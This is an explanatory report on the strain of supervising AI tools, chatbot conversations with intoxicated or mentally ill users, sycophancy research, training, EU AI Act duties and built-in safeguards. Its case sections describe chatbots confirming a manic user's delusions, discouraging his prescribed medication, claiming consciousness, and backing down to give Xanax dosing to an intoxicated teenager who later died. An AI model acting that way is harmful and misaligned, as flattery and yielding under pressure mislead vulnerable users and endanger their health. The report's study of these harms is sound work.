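Supervising AI may itself cause fatigue. In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers in the *Harvard Business Review*. They defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's mental capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, describing a mental fog or a "buzzing" feeling, headaches and slower decisions.

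Mental strain seemed to depend on the type of AI work. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that people whose AI work needed close oversight, such as reading and interpreting a chatbot's text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said this made them more productive, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

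The Decoder also reports that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. Burnout is emotional exhaustion from long-term stress, so the same person could have less burnout and more brain fry. Someone who hands routine paperwork to an agent may avoid tedious work but also lose the easy hours between hard decisions.

Workers with brain fry scored 11% higher on minor errors and 39% higher on major ones, according to Search Engine Journal. These scores reflect how often people said they made mistakes, not counted errors. Exhausted people may remember their mistakes better or judge them more harshly. If the findings about sonar operators apply here, tired people may also fail to notice some of their mistakes.

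The survey asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue that resulted from AI, so their answers depended on what they thought had caused it. Someone with a demanding job, a new baby and five AI tools might blame the tools. The survey also took place at only one point in time, and busy people may adopt more tools because they are already overloaded. Julie Bedard, the BCG partner who worked on the study, told Axios that the problem was appearing among people seen as high performers. Brain fry was less common where managers gave training and support, but those managers may also set more reasonable workloads.

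Even so, the survey raises doubt about how far the Berlin result applies to people who supervise AI at work. The students could check more because they had one system to watch and could let a minor task slip. A programmer running five agents has five main tasks and "too many decisions to make", as Bedard described the workers' complaint to Rogelberg. The programmer can then check one agent more carefully only by checking the others less.

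An experiment could test this by giving rested and sleep-deprived people either one simulated system or several to supervise, and planting the same wrong diagnosis in each. If the Berlin researchers were right about workload, the tired people's advantage should shrink or reverse as the number of systems grows. The brain fry researchers recommend limiting how many agents one person runs at a time, though their survey did not test whether a limit would reduce errors.

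## Chatbot conversations while intoxicated, distressed or mentally ill

In the Berlin experiment, the life-support aid gave the same wrong diagnosis whether the student was rested or had been awake all night. A chatbot's answers, however, depend on what the user types, so impairment can make the advice worse as well as the user's judgement of it. Someone who is drunk, frightened or losing touch with reality may get different answers from someone who isn't, and those answers can then calm the user, alarm them or make a false belief seem more likely.

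### How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and had long conversations with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). He later gave his doctors a transcript.

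The conversation shows how such a loop can work. The man started from the distorted premise that he had reached exceptional insight, and he asked whether he had "completed life". The chatbot replied agreeably that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". His claims then grew. He asked whether he had created a parallel universe and whether his insights could make him a billionaire, and the chatbot mostly encouraged him.

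The chatbot then explained away signs that the man was ill. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake an intense spiritual experience for a mental health crisis. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

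The chatbot sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts, but these warnings didn't address his beliefs. It agreed about the parallel universe, but only in the sense that his perception had changed. A well-rested reader would recognise the metaphor, but a person with mania might take it as confirmation.

After he recovered, the man wrote that he had come to trust AI because it had been reliable at home and at work for years. This resembles complacency, except that he extended his trust from ordinary tasks to a question about his own sanity. He also wrote that the conversation never had to end, "because the computer can always reply".

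Doctors detained him under mental health law, treated him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over the following weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking medication for part of that time and staying off drugs, so his recovery does not show that the chatbot made him ill. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

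Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Shah and Morrin cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen even to a user who updates their beliefs correctly on the evidence they receive. In the model, forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces false certainty but does not eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose facts that support what the user already thinks.

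A simpler calculation shows the effect of this selection. Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and each supporting fact doubles the odds. After the chatbot mentions ten such facts, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If it had also mentioned ten facts that each halved the odds, the probability would have ended at 1%. A user who suspected the selection could allow for it, but someone in a manic state is unlikely to suspect it.

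*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses chat logs that users submitted. Every user had encountered a chatbot that claimed romantic feelings or strong friendship for them, and one that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Some users invented rituals and coded messages to check that "their" chatbot was still there between sessions. The researchers studied conversations that had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

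### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, kratom (a herbal product with opioid-like effects) and Xanax (a sedative prescribed for anxiety). SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on 18 months of his chat logs, which his mother provided.

Nelson first asked ChatGPT about kratom in November 2023, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. It refused to answer and told him to see a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. Later versions gave him detailed advice on taking drugs and praised his plans. In February 2025, ChatGPT told him that a high dose of Xanax was unsafe with cannabis, but it gave him specific instructions after he changed "high" to "moderate" in his question.

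Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous amount of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers became more permissive. Nelson, who by then seemed to have mixed Xanax with kratom, asked whether the combination could blur his vision. He asked the chatbot not to go into the dangers because he didn't want to worry. It told him the blurring was normal and would probably wear off. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told SFGATE he would have said that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

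On the night he died, Nelson asked whether Xanax would relieve nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It also suggested a dose and offered more help if the nausea continued. His blood alcohol level was 0.125%, about one and a half times the usual US driving limit, according to the toxicology report. The combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom had probably suppressed his breathing.

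SFGATE concludes that Nelson did not follow the chatbot's advice. He did not follow its condition about alcohol, but the chatbot relied on a person who was already intoxicated to apply it. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom, and that chatbots fail to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. It is unclear whether Nelson would have taken the Xanax anyway, and he may also have used a stronger drug related to kratom.

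Nelson's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without necessary safety testing, and that the model advised their son in the authoritative language of a doctor. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder, that the chatbot backed down when he objected to its advice, and that his messages rose from a few dozen a month to about 1,400. The parents want damages, a pause in OpenAI's health product, and fixed refusals to questions about illicit drugs.

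In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says the chatbot did not give even the most basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. That is an overstatement, because the logs contain a warning that the combination was dangerous. PPC Land reports that the complaint also includes an earlier message from the same conversation in which the chatbot said mixing sedatives is "how people stop breathing". A better criticism is that the chatbot recommended the drug after giving the warning, which could make the danger seem under control.

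OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. In its statement in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company said that the chatbot "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that its current safeguards can identify distress and handle harmful requests safely.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

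In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how many users show possible signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so even small percentages represent many people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
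|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of messages in the second row uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so the rows cannot be added together.

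OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system to flag matching conversations. Nobody examined the users, so the flags are not diagnoses. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that could change materially, and acknowledged that catching enough of the real cases means some conversations will be flagged wrongly.

As with alarms for rare faults, many of the flagged cases may be false. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose 400,000 of 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, that would add about 240,000 people. The total would match OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, but more than 40% of the people flagged would show no such signs, and the system would miss 80,000 people who did.

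Even accurate figures for the share of ChatGPT users who are psychotic or suicidal would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's condition. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week for reasons unrelated to chatbots. People in distress may also be more likely to start a conversation with one, particularly at night when nobody else is awake. To estimate an effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who used chatbots more or less, and record who was already unwell at the start.

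### New illness, worsening illness and coincidence

News reports often use the term "AI psychosis" for three situations. A chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who had no symptoms, it might worsen existing symptoms, or the person might have become just as ill without the chatbot.

The best clinical evidence suggests that chatbots more often worsen existing psychotic symptoms than set off new ones. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. That leaves at most four patients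 in whom it could have set off new symptoms.

Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. These cases show that people can have delusions about AI without having used a chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, points out that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century.

Of the patients whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". If she is right, it would also be hard to tell a new illness from the worsening of an existing one, since someone may ask a chatbot about their first odd experiences weeks before anyone else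 notices them.

The 0.013% is probably too low, because it counts only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in their notes, and few would have thought to ask about it in 2023. The study also covers a single medical centre and uses a rating scale without clinical validation. The timing of the cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, contributed to them. Although 24 of the 28 cases came after its release in May 2024, that period made up more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing.

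Some cases of psychosis among chatbot users must be coincidental. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins around that age. If chatbots had no effect, about 22 of every 100 people that age who developed psychosis would still have used AI for such advice. The chair of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine nonetheless worries about chatbots, because psychosis often follows a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, in someone with an underlying vulnerability.

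Single cases can rarely settle the question. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

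*The Parallel Consultation*, a sceptical review of patients' use of chatbots, says that AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis, and that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, take the idea more seriously. They propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors to produce delusional ideas, but they call this mechanism provisional. The two positions are compatible, because a mechanism can be plausible before anyone has measured its effect.

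Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones, The Washington Times (2026) reports. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all three often replied inappropriately or only partly appropriately to the psychotic statements, although GPT-5 did better than the free version. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers wrote that the rates of such replies would be unacceptable in a clinical setting. They did not test how the replies affect patients.

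*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, includes comments from the people who rated the conversations. One wrote that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Another found that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses, but a third saw it redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. OpenAI reports a larger improvement in its own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, where an automated grader judged 92% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so some of these scores depend on who decides what a good reply is.

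Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If the recorded symptoms usually began before the heavy chatbot use, that would be evidence against chatbots causing new illness, though they could still have made existing illness worse.

### Seven chatbots and a problem drinker

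People who drink too much may prefer a chatbot to a doctor because they expect less judgement. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a study led from RAND, a US research institute, tested the quality of chatbots' advice. The researchers invented a person with a drinking problem and simulated a week of conversations with each of seven public chatbots, some general and some built for behavioural health. They based the 25 prompts on real Reddit posts. Four clinicians independently rated every transcript.

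On average, the chatbots scored highest on empathy, at 4.6 out of 5, and lowest on quality of information, at 2.7. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of guidance that was inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. This combination is risky because a warm reply may seem more trustworthy than it is, and a distressed or intoxicated reader is less likely to notice errors.

The chatbots' overall scores ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, so the choice of chatbot mattered a great deal. Those designed for behavioural health did not score significantly differently from the general ones, but with only seven chatbots, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

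All seven chatbots also avoided judgemental language and encouraged the user to believe they could change, which might help someone who is too ashamed to see a doctor. The test could not show whether this reduces drinking, because an invented drinker cannot get drunk, drink less or be persuaded by a reply. It measured the quality of the advice, but not how the chatbot and user affect each other.

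### Refusing or answering

Nelson's conversations show that refusing and answering badly can both put users at risk. In the first, he said he wanted to avoid an overdose, got no safety information and left. The fixed refusals his parents are asking for would have prevented the bad answers in his last conversation, but people who get a refusal may ask a forum or a friend instead, or take the drug knowing less about it.

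Which policy does less harm depends on how many people go ahead and how much risk each of them then takes. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dangerous combination of drugs:

| Chatbot's reply | People who go ahead | Risk of serious harm for each | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and says nothing else | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Explains the danger but gives no dose | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Reassures the user and gives a dose | 900 | 3% | 27 |

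The numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If a refusal persuaded 700 of the 1,000 to give up, 6 people would come to harm, fewer than with the explanation. The explanation also helps only if users can act on it, and an intoxicated person may forget a warning or skip to the part they wanted. A short instruction to call emergency services or a poison helpline is easier for them to follow than a list of conditions.

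In response to the question about blurred vision, Smolin would have kept talking to Nelson but warned him of the danger. A chatbot could similarly decline to recommend a drug while asking what else the user has taken, describing the signs of an overdose and urging them not to stay alone. This works only if the chatbot holds its position when the user objects. According to the complaint, the chatbot Nelson used did not.

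When a user has delusions, a chatbot can acknowledge their feelings without agreeing with their beliefs. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. Sheffield gives psychiatrists similar advice. She thinks validating a patient's experience may help the patient rely on clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of it.

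Some people have nobody else to ask, especially at night or where care is expensive. Others stop turning to the people around them. Nelson had close friends, and his mother had taken him to a clinic the day before he died, but she said he felt that ChatGPT was "his best friend". A chatbot that offers only to continue the conversation may deepen that isolation. It could instead ask who is nearby and encourage the user to wake them, which could bring in someone who is sober.

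## Training, licences and built-in safeguards

A chatbot that tells an intoxicated user to wake a friend still relies on the user to do it. Workplace safety specialists rank protections partly by how much they depend on people in this way. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, lists five levels, starting with the most effective. The best protection is to remove the hazard. Next come replacing it with something safer, engineering controls such as guards and barriers, administrative controls such as rules and training, and personal protective equipment such as gloves. Each has an equivalent for AI tools:

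| Level | Example with an AI tool | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A company gives its coding agent no access to the live database | Nothing |
| Substitute | A hospital replaces a chatbot that writes its own answers about doses with a search tool that opens the right page of a drug reference | Read the page |
| Engineer protection | Prescribing software refuses any dose above a fixed maximum | Nothing, if the dose exceeds the maximum |
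| Set rules and train | An employer teaches staff how the tool fails and limits how many agents each person runs | Remember the training and follow the rules |
| Protect the person | A programmer saves a copy of the files before starting an agent | Save a copy every time |

Training ranks below engineering as a safeguard because it needs constant effort from workers and their supervisors. A dose limit in the software protects patients even if their doctor started yesterday or has been awake all night, whereas a course protects them only if the doctor took it, remembers it and has the time and energy to apply it.

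Although a coding agent's permission request is part of the software, it is closer to a rule to check before approving than to an engineering control. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls need little action from users and prevent users from interfering with them. A permission request does nothing unless the user reads and understands it, and many users turn such requests off.

The hierarchy is only a general guide. An agent with no access to the database can't repair it either, and a fixed dose limit won't catch a dose that is safe for most people but dangerous for one patient. CDC also developed the hierarchy to protect workers, whereas an AI tool's errors often harm someone else. But CDC also notes that engineering controls tend to cost more at first and less over time, particularly when they protect many people. This applies especially well to software, since a single change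 to a chatbot can protect all of its users.

### What training achieves

Training people with a tool that fails seems to work better than warning them that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a simulated life-support system like the one the Berlin researchers later used to study sleep loss. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise the system with a decision aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and suggested a repair. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to report 2 of the 10 faults, and the researchers told these students what they had missed.

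In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice it in time. The first group had apparently learned as much from a single real failure as the second had from training, but training lets people experience their first failure where it can't hurt anyone.

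The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The trained students had learned to keep monitoring the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to check its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who practised with wrong diagnoses instead later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely between alarms.

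Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function a tool has. This would be difficult to do for a chatbot, which can invent a source, rely on a repealed law or leave out a crucial warning. A lawyer whose training included only invented cases may check that every case exists but not that it supports the argument.

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, so more checking would not have helped them. The groups were also very small. The test took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so it is unclear whether the benefit would have lasted.

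Two years later, Manzey co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training greatly reduced one kind of error but some trained students still made it.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that trained chatbot users are also vulnerable to errors in a chatbot's advice. In the trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output, diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, scores on those cases were about 24 percentage points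 lower. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but it does show that a serious problem remained after the training.

### Testing both kinds of mistake

Questionnaires are a poor way for an employer to find out whether training worked, because someone may know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact in their own work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only 3 of which tested what people could do.

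A test of checking should count how many errors a person catches and how many correct statements they wrongly change. Otherwise, the best strategy is to reject everything. Peh and colleagues combine the two with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct statements changed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a chatbot's draft contains 5 errors and 20 correct statements. Ana corrects all 5 errors but also changes 10 of the correct statements. Ben corrects 4 errors and changes 1 correct statement. Ana scores higher if only the errors caught are counted. But Ben is better at distinguishing errors from correct statements, because his d′ is about 2.1 and hers is about 1.4, after a standard adjustment for small numbers.

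How suspicious a user should be depends on the stakes and on how often the tool is wrong. In the simplest case, the user should change a statement when the evidence favours an error by more than this ratio:

(chance it is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (cost of a needless change ÷ cost of a missed error)

If one statement in 20 is wrong and a missed error does 10 times as much harm as a needless change, the user should intervene when the evidence is at least 1.9 times (19 ÷ 10) as likely to appear with a wrong statement as with a right one. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, this threshold falls to 0.19, so the user should intervene on much weaker evidence. A test for pharmacists should therefore reward more suspicion than a test for advertising copywriters.

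Candidates also need access to AI during the test, so some could pass by pasting in the questions. If pasting works with probability c, and a candidate has the skill to answer a question with probability F, the chance of answering it correctly is c + (1 − c)F. When c is 50%, a candidate with no skill answers half of the questions correctly, and the test needs about three times as many questions to be as precise as one where pasting never works.

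Peh and colleagues tried out a test of how well people work with AI by simulating candidates who copied an AI model's answer. Under their grading rules, only 1 of 155 such attempts passed. They then tried cleverer shortcuts, such as pasting a task in pieces, on 10 questions where plain copying had failed. The shortcuts failed in every condition on only 3 of them. The researchers work for an institute that is developing the test commercially, and they have not yet shown that it predicts how well real people work with AI.

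### Interfaces that encourage checking

A tool can also make its users think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three ways to do this. Some participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, some had to make their own decision before seeing it, and others had to wait for it to appear. Participants overrelied on the AI less with these designs than when it showed its advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

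Those ratings are a problem for developers, because users can switch to a chatbot that answers immediately. Deciding first also takes time. If it takes 30 seconds per item, someone who reviews 200 items a day will spend an extra 100 minutes. The method is therefore best for a few important decisions, such as diagnoses. It may also lead some people to defend their first opinion when the AI is right.

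Making checks easier avoids some of this conflict. In the earlier example, a quick check was worthwhile only if the tool's error rate was above 5.6%. If a better interface halved the effort of checking, the cutoff would fall to 2.8%, so users would still have reason to check a more accurate tool.

Explanations don't always make an AI's answers easier to check. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when they made it much easier to see whether the AI's route worked. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the evidence it had found. An explanation seems to help most when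 it gives users something to check for themselves, such as the relevant paragraph of a source.

Coding agents can also ask for approval less often. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. A filter lets 95% of the harmless actions go ahead and sends the rest to the user. It has a 90% chance of sending the dangerous one too. The user gets about 500 requests instead of 10,000, and the average share that are dangerous rises from 0.01% to 0.18%. The user therefore has more time for each request and more reason to read it. But dangerous requests are still rare enough to miss, and there is a 10% chance that the dangerous action goes ahead without the user seeing it.

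### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to train people and some to design systems that people can oversee. Article 4 originally required providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally, to ensure that their staff were AI literate. A 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, weakened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

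The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones. The new duty is easier to meet, but a company might satisfy it with a course that does nothing to reduce errors.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover only high-risk systems, which include many used to select job applicants or assess borrowers. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter because even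 a competent employee may not have time to override the system if their quota is too high.

Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch. Being aware of automation bias may also do little to prevent it, since many people who followed wrong advice in experiments had been warned that the tool could fail.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

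Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a system of the same type and model was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 without appointing the overseers that Article 26 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

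The European Commission can also limit some duties for AI in regulated products if other EU laws give at least equal protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore follow different design rules, but a hospital using its product would still need competent overseers.

People who use AI privately have no such duties. The Act exempts anyone using it for "a purely personal non-professional activity", according to the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Requiring people to take a course before asking a chatbot about their diet would be unreasonable, but the exemption means that only the chatbot's developer can be expected to protect them.

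The amended Act does require developers to build in protection in one area. Since 2 December 2026, they have not been allowed to sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The safeguards must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. This rule covers deliberate misuse, but lawmakers could take the same approach to foreseeable carelessness.

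### Licensing people, tasks or tools

Governments could go further and require a licence. A general licence would work like a driving licence and let its holder use any AI tool. A task licence would cover one kind of work, such as prescribing with a decision aid. A tool licence would cover one product, much as pilots must qualify to fly a particular type of aircraft.

Only a general licence would cover people who use chatbots at home, including those who ask about drugs or symptoms, but the burden would be very large for the benefit. A one-hour course for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would take a total of about 400,000 years of full-time work. The licence would also require chatbots to check users' identities, and it could stop people who have no doctor or lawyer from getting any advice. It also would not prevent harm from impairment, because someone who passed the test sober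 could use the chatbot drunk.

Licensing by task would concentrate testing on the work where errors are most serious. Medicine and law already have regulators that know which errors matter and could add AI to their existing exams. Task licences would also test domain expertise, which a general AI course could not do. The main difficulty is deciding which uses of AI a licence should cover. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes may not regard this as diagnosis, but a missing line in the summary could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Task licences would also do little about deadlines and quotas, and a licence does not guarantee careful work, since the lawyers who cited invented cases were already licensed to practise law.

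A licence for a particular tool would test tool expertise directly. Users could practise with the tool's real failures, as the students did in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Such a licence makes sense for a medical device that rarely changes, but is less practical for a chatbot, whose developer may replace the model several times a year. Peh and colleagues argue that their test questions must be checked again whenever the model changes. Even with the same model, adding six facts to one task reduced how often the model made a particular mistake from 9 in 10 attempts to 4 in 10. After that minor change, a user who had learned to expect the mistake would have understood the tool less accurately.

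Task licences therefore seem the most useful of the three for professionals, with extra training for tools that are both dangerous and stable. For the general public, regulating the product is probably better than regulating the user.

### Safeguards that respond to the user's state

Licences and courses assess people in advance, but a user's condition can change within hours. Some safeguards are designed to detect such changes. In 2021 the US Congress told the road safety agency, NHTSA, to issue a rule by 2024 that would require new cars to detect drunk or impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The system must work passively, without requiring the driver to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

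In December 2023, NHTSA was still gathering information on technology to prevent impaired driving. Its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023) considers measuring alcohol, monitoring how the driver behaves, or both. It says that avoiding false positives and telling kinds of impairment apart remain difficult. The kind of impairment matters because an alert may get a distracted or drowsy driver to pay attention again, but a drunk driver would still be impaired, so the car must not start, or must stop somewhere safe.

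Measuring only alcohol would not address the many road deaths caused by distraction and drowsiness. NHTSA estimates that alcohol impairment caused about 12,600 US road deaths in 2021, and distraction about 12,400. It attributes at least 684 to drowsiness. Its notice does not cover drugs other than alcohol because the technology and testing methods are not ready.

Even a very accurate drunk-driving detector could cause many false alarms. If one driver in 1,000 is drunk and the system wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000, it will strand about as many sober drivers as drunk ones. A stranded sober driver may be taking a child to hospital. A false warning sound does much less harm than a car that won't start, so the system should need stronger evidence to disable the car than to sound a warning. But drivers who hear frequent false warnings learn to ignore the real ones.

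Chatbots can judge a user's condition only from the conversation. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to safer models, suggests crisis helplines and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. A California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These reminders cost little to add and barely interrupt the user, but they are closer to training than to a guard on a machine because the user must choose to act on them, and a person with mania who has hardly slept for days can easily dismiss them.

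Stronger responses raise harder questions about privacy. A camera that detects drowsiness can also record who is in the car, and insurers, employers or the police may want the recordings. Carmakers can reduce this risk by having the car itself analyse the images and delete them immediately. A chatbot has to analyse what people write about their health, drug use and fears. If users expect it to report them, they may leave out facts it needs to give safe advice, such as what else they have taken.

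The case for overruling a driver is also stronger than the case for overruling a chatbot user, because a drunk driver may kill a stranger, while someone who talks to a chatbot all night mostly risks their own health. An adult may reasonably resent software that decides they are too upset to continue. This objection is weaker when the user is a child or has lost touch with reality, but a chatbot often can't tell whether either is true. A safeguard that changes the chatbot's behaviour, for example by making it stop agreeing with a delusion, restricts the user less than one that ends the conversation.

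Some tools can protect impaired users without monitoring them for impairment. A coding agent could hold every permanent deletion for 12 hours and let the user cancel it during that time. This would help someone who was drunk, exhausted or in a hurry. However, careful users would have to wait too, and some deletions are urgent. Cars cannot use this method because actions such as braking must take effect immediately.

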